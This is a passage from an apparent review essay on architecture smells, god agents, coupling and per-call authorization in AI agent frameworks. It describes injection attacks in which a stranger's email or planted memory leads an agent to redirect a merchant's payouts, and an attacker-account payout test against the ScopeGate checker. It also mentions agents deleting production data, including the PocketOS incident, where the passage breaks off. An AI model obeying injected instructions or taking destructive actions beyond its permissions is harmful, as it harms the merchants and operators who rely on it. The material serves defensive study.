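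More importantly, Sultana and colleagues found at least one of the smells they looked for in all 293 vulnerable classes, but also in 97% of the classes with no known vulnerability. Knowing only that a class had a smell was therefore almost useless as a warning.

The same problem is even plainer in *Architecture Smells vs. Concurrency Bugs* (Tamburri, Arcelli Fontana and colleagues, 2023). Concurrency bugs arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another. In a deadlock, for example, two parts each wait for something the other holds, so neither can continue. The researchers expected dependency cycles to accompany deadlocks. They examined 125 releases of five large data-processing systems and found no correlation of 0.20 or higher between any smell and any type of concurrency bug.

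They also searched for rules of the form "if this smell is present, a bug is present". The rule for cyclic dependencies held in 77.9% of cases, but every case had a cyclic dependency, so this was simply the overall rate of bugs. The rule's lift, which is its success rate divided by that overall rate, was therefore 1, meaning that knowing about the smell did not help predict bugs. Tamburri and colleagues still argue that some relationship exists and depends on the type of project. The correlations for single projects do vary, but they point in opposite directions. Cycles went with fewer bugs of one locking type in Accumulo (−0.33) and with more of them in Spark (0.42), where there were only two such bugs.

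These results conflict less with those of Mo and colleagues than they seem to. Sultana's and Tamburri's teams used detectors that analyze only the code, whereas the strongest results in Mo's study came from the three anti-patterns whose detection also uses revision history.

Later work is just as divided. *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells in Simulation Modelling* (2024) found no significant association between any single smell and bugs in simulation software. But *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024) summarizes an earlier analysis of 39 commercial projects in which files with poor quality scores were 15 times as prone to defects. In its review of related work, *On the correlation between Architectural Smells and Static Analysis Warnings* (2024) cites studies with conflicting findings on whether code smells reveal architectural problems.

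### Big files have more of everything

Anti-patterns and bug fixes could both be more common in long files without either causing the other. A file of 5,000 lines has more places for a bug and more room for dependencies than a file of 50, and developers have more reasons to open it.

Mo and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the program does not merely list long files. In Avro, one of their projects, only 24% of the Unstable Interface instances were among the longest 10% of files, and they report consistent results elsewhere. But 24% is still more than double the share expected if length made no difference, which is about 10%. Feng and colleagues add that an earlier study by the same group found higher bug rates in flagged files even after adjusting for length.

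Some of these researchers later ran a harder test, and their method did worse. In *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021) ran six analysis tools on 14,795 files from ten projects. One tool, DV8, contains the detector that Mo and colleagues built. This time they calculated correlations across individual files instead of group averages. File length had a correlation of at least 0.5 with bug fixes in seven projects, Crossing in five and Unstable Interface in four.

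They then divided the scores by the number of lines in each file. Modularity Violation still reached 0.5 in four projects, but Unstable Interface did so in only one and Crossing in none. No measure taken from the code alone reached 0.5 in any project, although they did not test Clique and Package Cycle separately. Lefever and colleagues conclude that most of the measures are no more informative than "big files are bad".

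The tools also measured the same system differently. In NiFi, a data-processing system, one tool found 41 packages involved in cycles, while another found 164. A reviewer's verdict on a project may therefore depend on which tool they use.

Earlier research cited by Sultana and colleagues, who did not adjust for class size themselves, found that god classes had more defects than other classes before adjusting for size but fewer afterwards. A team that splits a god class into ten small ones might therefore end up with just as many bugs, spread over more files. Size also matters for maintenance effort. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2012) studied programmers adapting four systems to a changed platform. They found that smells had a limited effect on effort, and that file size and the number of past revisions were better indicators.

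### The same commits on both sides

Another problem with the three strongest anti-patterns is that the same commits can produce both the anti-pattern and the bug count. In the invented example, suppose developers find three bugs in how the shop rounds prices, and fix each one in a single commit that changes Price and the same 12 dependents. Price then has 12 dependents that have changed with it more than twice, so the program flags an Unstable Interface. Those three commits also give each of the 13 files a count of three bug fixes, so the anti-pattern and the bugs match perfectly.

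Mo and colleagues used each project's whole history both to detect anti-patterns and to count bug fixes, so their study cannot rule this out. They call the analysis retrospective and say that they "did not explore the predictive power" of the anti-patterns. The method may still be useful for describing where a project has had trouble. In a separate study of eight industrial projects, developers agreed that the flagged areas were the costly ones, and six of the eight teams planned to restructure their code or had already begun.

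Three of the six anti-patterns are defined without revision history, which is the best answer to the charge of circularity. In all 19 projects, files in a Clique, an Unhealthy Inheritance or a Package Cycle had more bug fixes than other files. But the ratios are much smaller than for the other three anti-patterns, and they aren't adjusted for file length. The program also analyzed the code as it stood at the end of the period, after the bugs had been fixed. Feng and colleagues suggest that hurried security patches may damage the architecture, in which case some of the bugs came before the anti-patterns.

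In Lefever's results, Modularity Violation, which counts only co-changes between files with no dependency to explain them, did better than a plain count of the files that had changed along with a given file. This also favours the method, because it shows that using history does not guarantee a high correlation and suggests that the mismatch between history and structure is informative in itself.

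Researchers need to know when each bug entered the code to tell whether an anti-pattern came before it. Kermansaravi, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Design Anti-pattern and Design Pattern Mutations and Their Change- and Fault-proneness*, took a snapshot of seven Java systems every 500 commits. They traced the lines repaired in each bug fix back to the earlier commits that had last changed them and had likely introduced the bug. Classes whose anti-patterns had changed form between snapshots had more faults than classes whose design patterns had changed form. But the researchers also cite their earlier finding that classes in anti-patterns connected to design patterns changed more often and had fewer faults than other classes.

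A direct test of prediction would run the detector on the first two years of a project, count the bugs in the third, and check whether the detector predicted them better than a forecast based only on file length and past bug fixes. Neither Mo's team nor Feng's ran such a test.

### Comparing one project with another

A correlation between anti-patterns and bug fixes within each project is not enough to predict which of two agent frameworks will fail more often. In Mo's data, files with no anti-patterns in the database Derby averaged 1.4 bug fixes, while files with three in Camel averaged 0.9. The researchers identified fixes through links between commits and bug reports, so Derby may have more bugs, or its developers may be more diligent about adding those links.

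The reversal is sharper in Tamburri's data. Spark had about 4,400 dependency cycles per release and fewer than one concurrency bug, while ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, had about 1,600 cycles per release and six concurrency bugs. Ranking the two by cycles would have wrongly predicted more concurrency bugs in Spark. What a program does probably affects its number of concurrency bugs more here than how tidy its code is.

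Dividing by length doesn't solve this either. When researchers ranked the four systems in Sjøberg's study by smells per line of code, the largest one ranked better than it should have because of its size. Among the other three, which were about equally long, the ranking correctly identified the system that was hardest to maintain. Smells may therefore help to compare projects of similar size, but this evidence comes from only three systems.

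### Agent projects with short histories

The anti-patterns with the strongest results are the hardest to find in a new project. An Unstable Interface needs more than 10 dependents that have each changed with it at least three times, and the youngest project in Mo's study had two years of commits. An agent framework a few months old may have hardly any files that qualify, however poor its design. Coding agents could instead cause false positives. If they commit dozens of files at once, the co-change counts will rise quickly, mostly because of how the agents batch their work.

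A reviewer can look for cycles and unhealthy inheritance on a project's first day because finding them requires only the source code. The evidence that they predict faults is weaker, though, and comes from Java and C# projects. Unhealthy inheritance also can't occur in languages without inheritance. File length is easy to measure in any language, so an anti-pattern should be shown to predict failures better than a list of the longest files before anyone offers it as a warning sign for agents.

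Bug fixes are also only one of the outcomes that matter for an agent. Of the three ways to lose a customer table, only the scaffold bug corresponds to a bug fix. The malicious support ticket and the botched data transfer both depended on the agent's permissions, which none of the six anti-patterns measures.

*An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* (Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, 2019) catalogued design flaws of that other kind. A designer may leave out a security check, choose an unsuitable one, or choose a good one that a programmer then implements badly. In Chromium, PHP and the email program Thunderbird, such flaws most often affected input validation, user authorization and limits on what the system exposes to outsiders. A program that maps dependencies would not detect a missing authorization check, because there is no code for it to analyze. Tymshare's compiler could have overwritten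 the billing records even if it had passed all six of Mo's tests.

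## God objects and tight coupling in agent frameworks

Suppose a shop builds an AI agent to answer questions about orders. Over the next few months, its developers add tools for refunds, stock, deliveries and the mailing list. Each tool comes with another paragraph of instructions, until one model has a ten-page prompt and 30 tools. Practitioners call this a god agent. It grows the same way as the overgrown class in SourceMaking's library program, and ends up with every permission that any of its jobs requires.

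The scaffold can contain a god object too, even if each agent is small. One orchestrator class may build the prompts, select which agent acts next, run the tools and handle the errors, so most changes to the system require editing that class.

Shared memory creates tight coupling that is harder to see. Suppose the shop splits its agent into three but has them share one file of notes. If the delivery agent wrongly notes that a parcel never arrived, the refund agent repays the customer. A program that maps dependencies would miss this connection, because neither agent's code mentions the other.

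An agent can also be a god object by one measure and not by another. Mini SWE-agent, which its developers describe as a 100-line coding agent, gives one model the whole job. Its range of duties makes it a god agent, but a tool that counts lines would flag almost nothing. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that simple designs can perform well.

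### Claims and measurements about god agents

Most claims about god agents come from practitioners' posts that give no data. Liu (2026) repeats several of them in *Avoiding God Agents*, including that the industry has largely given up on single all-purpose agents for production use. Liu also says that a god agent typically loads 20 or more tool descriptions, which fill 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (short chunks of text) and lead it to confuse its tools. This effect is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same model more and more tools and counting the wrong calls.

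Liu measured the code of 17 systems, including older agent platforms, game engines and recent frameworks for language models. The 12 measures cover size, complexity, cohesion and coupling. For coupling, Liu counted how many classes depend on a given class and how many it depends on. Liu then calculated the class's instability by dividing the second number by the sum of the two, so a class with two dependents and eight dependencies has an instability of 0.8.

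Liu did not compare any of these measures with bugs or failures, so we can't tell from them whether a tightly coupled framework fails more often. The study's purpose was to compare the 17 systems with Liu's own game engine, which came second of the 18 in a combined ranking of agent code. The engine splits each agent into three parts, one of which still has more than 75 attributes. SourceMaking's warning level for a single class is 60 attributes and operations, although the engine may spread that part over several classes.

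### 409 bugs in five frameworks

In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They left out model mistakes and errors in programs built on the frameworks. They sorted the bugs by symptom, cause and location, using five layers.

| Layer | What it does | Share of bugs | Fixes that included a test |
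|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Sends requests to models and interprets the replies | 25% | 47% |
| Orchestration | Defines agents and tasks, and decides who acts next and when to stop | 20% | 66% |
| Action | Runs tools and code | 15% | 61% |
| Knowledge | Stores memory, retrieves documents and passes on state | 14% | 45% |
| Infrastructure | Runs the main loop, carries messages and keeps logs | 13% | 31% |

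The remaining 13% were in documentation.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the first row because the model layer has the largest share of bugs (25%) and developers added tests to only 47% of its fixes. But 47% is only slightly below the 51% average for all fixes outside documentation, and infrastructure is much further behind. The 25% also isn't adjusted for the amount of code. If the model layer makes up a quarter of the code, it is no more prone to bugs than the rest. As with long files in ordinary software, nobody can tell whether it is more prone to bugs without adjusting for size.

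Most of the causes were ordinary. General programming errors accounted for 52% of the bugs, most often because the code had no provision for some case. Another 12% were documentation errors, 11% came from dependencies or the environment, and 3% were users' own mistakes. The remaining 22%, or 88 bugs, were specific to agents:

- In 48 bugs, the framework and a model's interface did not match. One Gemini model, for example, paid attention only to the last of several system messages, so AutoGen's developers merged them into one.
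- In 24, the framework mishandled the information an agent needs. A manager agent in SmolAgents could not delegate work because its prompt called a parameter "request" when the code expected "task".
- In 16, the framework coordinated agents wrongly. AutoGen lost track of loops in a workflow and stopped before any agent had started.

Few of the 409 bugs are clearly architectural. Adding the 35 dependency faults and 19 badly designed classes to all 88 agent-specific bugs gives 142, or about 35%. That count is generous, since it includes bugs that aren't architectural, such as the wrong word in the SmolAgents prompt. A design problem can also be classified as something else. CrewAI's planning feature silently called an OpenAI model even when the user had chosen another company's, so it failed for anyone without an OpenAI key. This hidden dependency is a good example of tight coupling, but Zhang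 and colleagues filed it under documentation because the instructions didn't mention the key.

These figures only modestly support the novelty view. About a fifth of the bugs are in agent-specific categories, and the largest group of those resembles the trouble any program has when an outside service expects a different format.

The frameworks had similar kinds of bugs despite their different designs. LangGraph follows a graph that the developer draws, CrewAI assigns roles to agents, and SmolAgents has its agents write code. Zhang and colleagues compared the frameworks with a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. The score ranges from 0, for distributions that don't overlap, to 1, for identical distributions. The scores were 0.80 to 0.88 for causes, 0.76 to 0.86 for symptoms and 0.62 to 0.81 for layers.

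Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared architectural patterns, but it could equally reflect ordinary coding errors found in any software. Either way, a developer cannot use a pattern that all the frameworks share to decide which framework to avoid. The score also compares the mix of bugs in each framework, not how many there are.

A smaller experiment comes closer to prediction. The researchers took 35 of the bugs, looked for counterparts in the latest versions of the other frameworks, and found at least one for 16 of the bugs (46%). Of the 29 counterparts, 14 were loose matches that shared only a general pattern and appeared in a different component or context. Still, a bug list from one framework seems useful for deciding where to look for bugs in another.

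### Developers' own agents

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) sorts bugs in agents built with such frameworks into 11 types, using 1,268 posts and code samples selected from 4,341 on Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. The types include faulty logic, wrong settings, missing libraries and a parser that cannot read the model's answer, but none describes a program badly divided into parts. People usually ask for help because something doesn't run, so a god agent that runs but is hard to maintain would produce few such posts.

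Most of the code smells that researchers have counted in this software are also small. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) searched 200 open-source projects for five of these smells and found at least one in 60.5% of the projects.

| Smell | What the code does | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| No structured output | Expects data in fixed fields but lets the model answer in free text | 40.5% |
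| Unbounded limits | Sets no maximum for answer length, waiting time or retries | 38.0% |
| Temperature not set | Leaves the randomness of answers at the provider's default | 36.5% |
| No version pinning | Requests a model by a general name that can later refer to a newer version | 36.0% |
| No system message | Gives the model no standing instructions | 34.5% |

A developer can fix most of these by changing a line or two in a single model call, so they are weak evidence of how the program is divided. Two do involve coupling, because a program without structured output depends on how the model phrases its answer, and one without version pinning can behave differently when the provider updates the model.

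*LLM Code Smells*, the larger study that followed, tested the detector against 381 files checked by hand. About 91% of the smells the detector reported were real, but it found only 72% of those present. The true share of affected projects is therefore probably higher than the study's figure of 73.5%, which would make a smell even less useful for predicting which projects will fail.

### One model in nine frameworks

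Bug counts can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the model. To separate the two, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) holds the model and task fixed and changes one part of the architecture at a time. It reports large differences, though the most striking ones need qualification.

Orogat and colleagues first asked GPT-4o mini "What is 2+2?" through each of nine frameworks. A direct request to the model took about half a second. The slowest framework, Concordia, took 30.6 seconds, or 62 times as long. Concordia is a simulation tool in which a model acts as a game master and narrates the outcome of each action. A minimal version that the researchers built with the same basic structure took barely longer than the direct request, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation.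 The slowest of the other frameworks took about 2.6 times as long as a direct request.

CrewAI's planning feature has the model write a plan in a fixed format before answering. In tests of this feature with the small model Qwen-7B, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69.9% to 37.6%. A free-form plan instead raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 13.0% to 28.7%. These were the largest loss and gain reported. Qwen-7B broke the required format on 84.7% of the mathematics problems, and CrewAI could not read the plan when that happened. Such a rigid interface is a kind of tight coupling, because a misplaced field in one part stops the next.

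The three newest models never broke the format, and neither kind of plan changed their accuracy by more than four points. The same design flaw was serious with a weak model but, apart from the extra time, nearly harmless with a strong one, so a reviewer would need to know which model the system will use.

Formatting failures cannot fully explain the losses in models below the frontier, although Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to these failures. GPT-4.1 never broke the format, but its score on 100 harder mathematics problems dropped from 86% to 60% with CrewAI's plan.

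Memory tests give better evidence that architecture matters. A framework that searched its stored text scored 33.2 on finding facts with a small open model and only 33.7 with the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding recent conversation to the search raised the score with the small model to 44.9. On questions about whole long documents, however, the stronger model raised the score from 30.4 to 46.8. None of the frameworks had a built-in way to revise or remove a stored fact, so in the shop, the false note about the parcel would stay in the file even if another agent later added a correction.

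The researchers ran most configurations only once. Their five repeats of some planning tests varied by at most 4.1 points, so the large differences are probably real.

### Splitting one agent into several

The standard remedy for a god object is to split it, and agent developers already do this routinely. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 papers and found that assigning roles to cooperating agents was the most common of 16 design patterns.

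Sander and colleagues tested the remedy on 89 computer tasks, such as setting up a server. In the first version, a single agent did everything. The three-agent version added a tester and a summarizer, and the five-agent version added an explorer and an approver. The seven-agent version separated planning from execution. Each agent wrote a summary to a group chat that all later agents read.

| Number of agents | Tasks solved with GPT-5 mini | Tasks solved with GPT-5 nano |
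|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% |

With GPT-5 mini, splitting one agent into three solved about four more tasks per run, and using five agents added less than one more. The seven-agent version did worse mainly because it ran out of time. It averaged 50 timeouts, compared with about three for the single agent, so a longer limit might have changed the result. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, splitting the agent made almost no difference. In every version, fewer than half of the tasks solved at least once were solved on every run.

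A better model helped much more. The five-agent version solved 71.5% of tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex, which is about average for agents using that model on the public leaderboard. The team did not test a single-agent version with GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is unknown whether splitting helps with that model.

In Orogat's experiments, agents that could talk only to their neighbours failed to reach agreement across a large group, while agents that could all talk to one another agreed within three rounds. When the task was to pair off, 50 fully connected agents scored only 0.24, compared with 0.80 for a hierarchy, but the hierarchy had 13 rounds and the connected group had three. Tight coupling isn't a fault in itself, since it was necessary for the first task and may have hindered the second.

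### How groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) contains the most widely used list of such failures. Six experts read records of agents at work and derived 14 types of failure. The dataset now has 1,642 records from seven systems, labelled by a language model. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The models are now well out of date, so the failure types are more likely to still apply than the failure rates.

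*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarizes the three groups of failure types. System design issues include agents that ignore the task or don't know when to stop. Misalignment between agents covers lost conversations and ignored messages, and verification failures are missing or incorrect checks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts system design at 44.2% and misalignment between agents at 32.3%, which leaves 23.5% for verification. It presents the figures as results from its own agents, but its system design figures match Cemri's.

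"System design" here covers more than architecture. It includes repeating a step (15.7% of failures) and disobeying the task specification (11.8%), both of which a single agent can do. Cemri and colleagues clarified the roles of the agents in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, which raised its success rate by 9.4% with the same model. That shows that instructions matter, but it is not evidence about how the system's code is divided.

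Two follow-ups examine whether a system's design determines the kind of failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a taxonomy from October 2026, classifies failures among agents that keep separate contexts. Three of Cemri's types, including step repetition, assume a shared process and have no counterpart in this taxonomy. Separate contexts remove those failures but introduce others, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has an ability it needs.

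*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and says predicting the type of failure from a system's specification "appears feasible". In one of its cases, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. A reviewer could have noticed the missing check in advance. But the paper matched three cases to Cemri's list after they failed, and one did not fit cleanly, so the claim still needs testing on systems whose results nobody knows yet.

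### Ten steps in a row

In a pipeline, each step depends on the one before. Suppose a task has ten steps, agents get each one right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If splitting the work adds three equally reliable handoffs, the chance falls to 0.95^13, or about 51%.

Suppose the developers add a check after step five. The first five steps all succeed 77.4% of the time (0.95⁵), and so do the last five. The benefit depends on how good the check is and what happens when it finds an error.

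| Design | Right result | Wrong result | Run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% |
| Perfect check, stop on error | 59.9% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Perfect check, redo the first half once | 73.4% | 21.5% | 5.1% |
| Check that catches half of errors, redo once | 66.6% | 32.1% | 1.3% |

The figures assume that the check never rejects good work, runs again after the redo, and stops the run if it finds another error.

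Stopping on an error more than halves the number of wrong results but does not increase the number of right ones. The redo is probably better for a report that someone will read before acting on it, but stopping may be worth the lost work for a payment or a deletion.

Real errors are not independent, which can help or hurt. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and succeed at every step, while the other half succeed at 90% per step, for an average of 95%. A ten-step chain then succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 60% if errors were independent, because the errors cluster in the hard tasks. But retrying is less likely to help on those tasks, and a checker that shares the worker's misunderstanding will miss the error.

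Sander and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment. Later agents tended to accept how earlier ones had framed the problem. In the five-agent version with GPT-5 mini, the approver sent work back in only 19 of 257 attempts, even though the system failed about two-thirds of the time. Sander and colleagues recommend telling checkers to look actively for faults, but they did not test whether this helps.

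Checking each part is not enough either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a system can fail through the interaction of parts that each work as designed, so someone also has to check the whole. In the shop, the refund agent might correctly follow its rule about missing parcels and pass its check, and only a comparison with the courier's records would reveal the mistake.

### Unreliability and harm

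The evidence linking god objects and tight coupling to unreliability is mostly indirect, and the evidence linking them to harm is weaker still. The studies measured crashes, delays, wrong answers and unfinished tasks. In Zhang's sample, about two-thirds of the bugs caused an error or prevented the framework from starting. A crash can do damage, for example by leaving a transfer half finished, but it usually stops the agent from doing anything more.

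Silent faults are more dangerous, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes failures nobody noticed or reported. It does include 14 bugs in which a framework ignored a user's settings. In one, LangChain ignored the number of graphics processors the user had requested, which only slowed the program. The same kind of bug could be serious in a setting that limits which tools an agent may use.

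These designs could plausibly cause harm. An all-purpose agent can do more damage with one bad call than an agent with a single tool, and shared memory can carry a planted instruction from one agent to the rest. Orogat and colleagues suggest that future work measure how far such instructions spread, how long false memories last and how often agents use tools without authorization, none of which their experiments covered.

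The botched data transfer shows why reliability is a poor substitute for those measurements. The agent deleted the customer table and the transfer then ran without errors, so no bug report would have followed. A tester agent that checked only for errors would have approved the result. A more reliable system could make this kind of failure worse. If an agent needs ten steps to reach something its operators have put off limits, it gets there about 60% of the time when each step has a 95% chance of success, and about 90% of the time when each step has a 99% chance.

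## Ambient authority in agent frameworks and stored credentials

God agents often have far more permissions than the people giving them orders, as Tymshare's compiler did. They get these extra permissions mainly because developers give them powerful tools without limiting their use, and because people leave passwords and access tokens where an agent can read them.

### The condition for a confused deputy

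Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe permissions as a graph. People, agents and databases are points, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access the second. If R is the set of all arrows, an agent is a confused deputy when three things are true:

1. (user, resource) ∉ R. The user may not access the resource.
2. (agent, resource) ∈ R. The agent may.
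3. The agent accesses the resource because the user asked it to.

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees everyone's pay without breaking into anything.

Software can test for this condition fairly easily, because the test depends only on who is logged in and what each party may access. Capability misuse is harder to detect. Siu and colleagues define it as an action that the agent has permission to take but that doesn't serve its task, such as reading a user's medical records when asked to suggest recipes. Detecting it requires judging what the task calls for. A second language model can attempt this, but Siu and colleagues doubt that it would judge consistently.

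Restricting an agent to what its user may access is the obvious remedy for a confused deputy, but it would rule out some useful services. Suppose the company wants employees to be able to ask for the average salary in their department. The agent must read individual salaries to calculate it, so it needs access that the employee lacks. Similarly, Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its users had no reason to access.

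Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy more narrowly than is common, considering only the logged-in user's permissions. If a stranger's email leads an agent to redirect a merchant's income, they classify this as prompt injection because the user is the merchant, who is allowed to change where the income goes. Mellafe Zuvic calls it a confused deputy because the stranger lacks the permission that the agent uses. This broader sense is closer to Hardy's story, in which the person who supplied the file name caused the problem.

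### Choosing tools and checking calls

Developers can limit an agent in advance by choosing its tools, but each call still needs its own authorization. A shop that gives its agent a refund tool still has to decide whether a particular refund is allowed, such as €4,000 to an account that nobody at the shop recognizes.

Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe, have no per-call authorization by default. He searched their public source code for any step that refuses a call when its values break a policy. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use.

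| Framework | Default limits | What happens to the values in a call |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | A list of tools, and usually a check that inputs have the right format | The tool receives them. Monitoring code can observe the call, but its return value cannot block it. |
| LlamaIndex | A list of tools | The tool receives them. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" message and no security alert follows. |
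| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of actions and a key with restricted powers | The toolkit forwards amounts, customers and web addresses to Stripe. |

The audit covers particular versions of the public code but not Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. Developers who want human approval in LangChain or LlamaIndex have to add it themselves.

With the current defaults in these frameworks, a developer who forgets to write the rule gets no check. The frameworks' makers don't know which bank accounts belong to a merchant, so someone else has to write the rule, but a framework could refuse to run a tool that moves money until the developer supplies one. Mellafe Zuvic treats the gap as a design choice and does not report a vulnerability in any of the three frameworks.

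All three frameworks lack the check, so its absence doesn't help anyone choose the safest one. Its absence might be a better warning sign in finished applications, because only some developers will have added the check, but Mellafe Zuvic did not survey applications.

### A payout call with and without the check

To show what the gap allows, Mellafe Zuvic built a tool that changes the account into which a merchant receives money. He used a fixed model output so that the test would run the same way each time. The output was a call to `update_payout_account` with the account number `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's default code handled it as follows:

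1. It extracted the tool's name and the account number from the model's output.
2. It looked up the name in its list of tools and found a match.
3. It passed the account number to the tool, which expected a piece of text and got one.
4. The tool ran and made the attacker's account the destination for the merchant's money, in a mock payment system.

A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program he wrote that checks each call against a policy before the tool runs. The operator writes the policy, and the model cannot change it. The table shows what happened to that call and to a refund whose amount is NaN, a special value explained below.

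| Stage | Condition for passing | Payout to the attacker | Refund of NaN to a real customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy includes this tool | Passes | Passes |
| Authorization | Any restricted values are on the operator's list | Refused | Passes |
| Money ceiling | The amount is an ordinary number from zero up to the limit | Not reached | Refused |
| Idempotency | The call has a trusted key, where the policy requires one, to prevent repeats | Not reached | Not reached |
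| Default deny | The call has passed every other stage without an error | Not reached | Not reached |

The operator's list contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refused the payout at the second stage and the tool never ran.

The refund illustrates a bug in ScopeGate's first money check. NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether NaN is greater than another number always returns false, so a program that refuses only amounts greater than €500 lets NaN through. The corrected version requires the amount to be finite and within the limits. A security researcher wrote this check to stop bad payments and still got it wrong at first, so a reviewer has to test such checks as well as confirm that they exist.

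Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared attacks on the corrected version, some using look-alike letters or invisible characters, and none succeeded. He then had a language model make 40 attempts and told it the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, as well as nine malformed calls and two harmless ones.

This is a small test. Even if nearly 10% of such attacks could succeed, 29 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20. The evidence on usability is thinner, since Mellafe Zuvic tested only ten harmless calls with two models. ScopeGate allowed all ten, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of harmless calls would also allow all ten about one time in 18.

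More tests of the same calls would add little, because ScopeGate always returns the same result for the same call under the same policy. The quality of the policy matters more. With only one approved account on the list, the agent cannot move the merchant to a new bank until a person adds the new account, which would leave little for the agent to do.

The money ceiling also applies to each refund separately, so the five stages would not prevent 20 different refunds just below the limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems, which were limiting such accumulated effects and enforcing permissions at the moment of the call.

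### What capability-based designs cost

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities, Hardy's preferred remedy, to individual tool calls. The agent holds no standing permissions and instead requests a signed token for each call. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

In AgentCap's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. To get one, the agent must state an approved purpose and hold a valid token for reading the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, so the agent can't pay someone whose name it found only in a retrieved document. In tests with planted text, AgentCap lowered the attack success rate on both models, reaching zero on GPT-5.4.

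The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the main drawbacks are preparation and refused work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each type of application, specifying each tool's permitted purposes and, where relevant, its sensitive inputs and the output fields to distrust. They also wrote a program to check policies for contradictions. It found that under a customer-service policy no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. They then had to correct a similar mistake in the banking policy.

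The trust score could also lead to refused work. Each agent starts at 0.8, every refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal reduces a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to get back above 0.8. If the refusal came from a badly written policy, a customer might wait a long time to pay a bill. In the 23 settings Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested, the legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, but that is too few requests to show how often this problem would occur.

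Progent, an earlier system, reduces preparation by having the model write a policy at run time. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison, it stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed fewer ordinary tasks, because its policies often rejected legitimate values that their rules did not cover.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent in a delegation chain to the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. Suppose a manager may read orders and issue refunds, a planning agent may issue refunds and send emails, and a third agent may do all three. When the third agent works for the manager through the planner, it may only issue refunds. This rule would prevent the salary leak, but it would also block the average-salary service unless the company set up a separate source of permission for it.

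| Design | Who prepares the policy | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator | No refusals in ten harmless calls |
| AgentCap | The developer, for each type of application | 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Progent | The model, at run time | About 13 points fewer tasks completed with GPT-4o |
| Tallam's architecture | The company, which also has to connect it to its network, identity, device and data controls | Not measured on a live agent benchmark |

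AgentCap's figures represent very few tasks. The largest loss, 7.2 points, is seven tasks out of 97, and the smallest is one out of 51. Each condition ran only once, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

These designs also depend on the agent having no other way to act. ScopeGate protects only the tools that pass through it, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot bypass their gateway. A coding agent that can run any command can use a password it finds to contact an outside service directly.

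### The PocketOS deletion

That happened at PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the company that hosted the data, gave its own account on its blog (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

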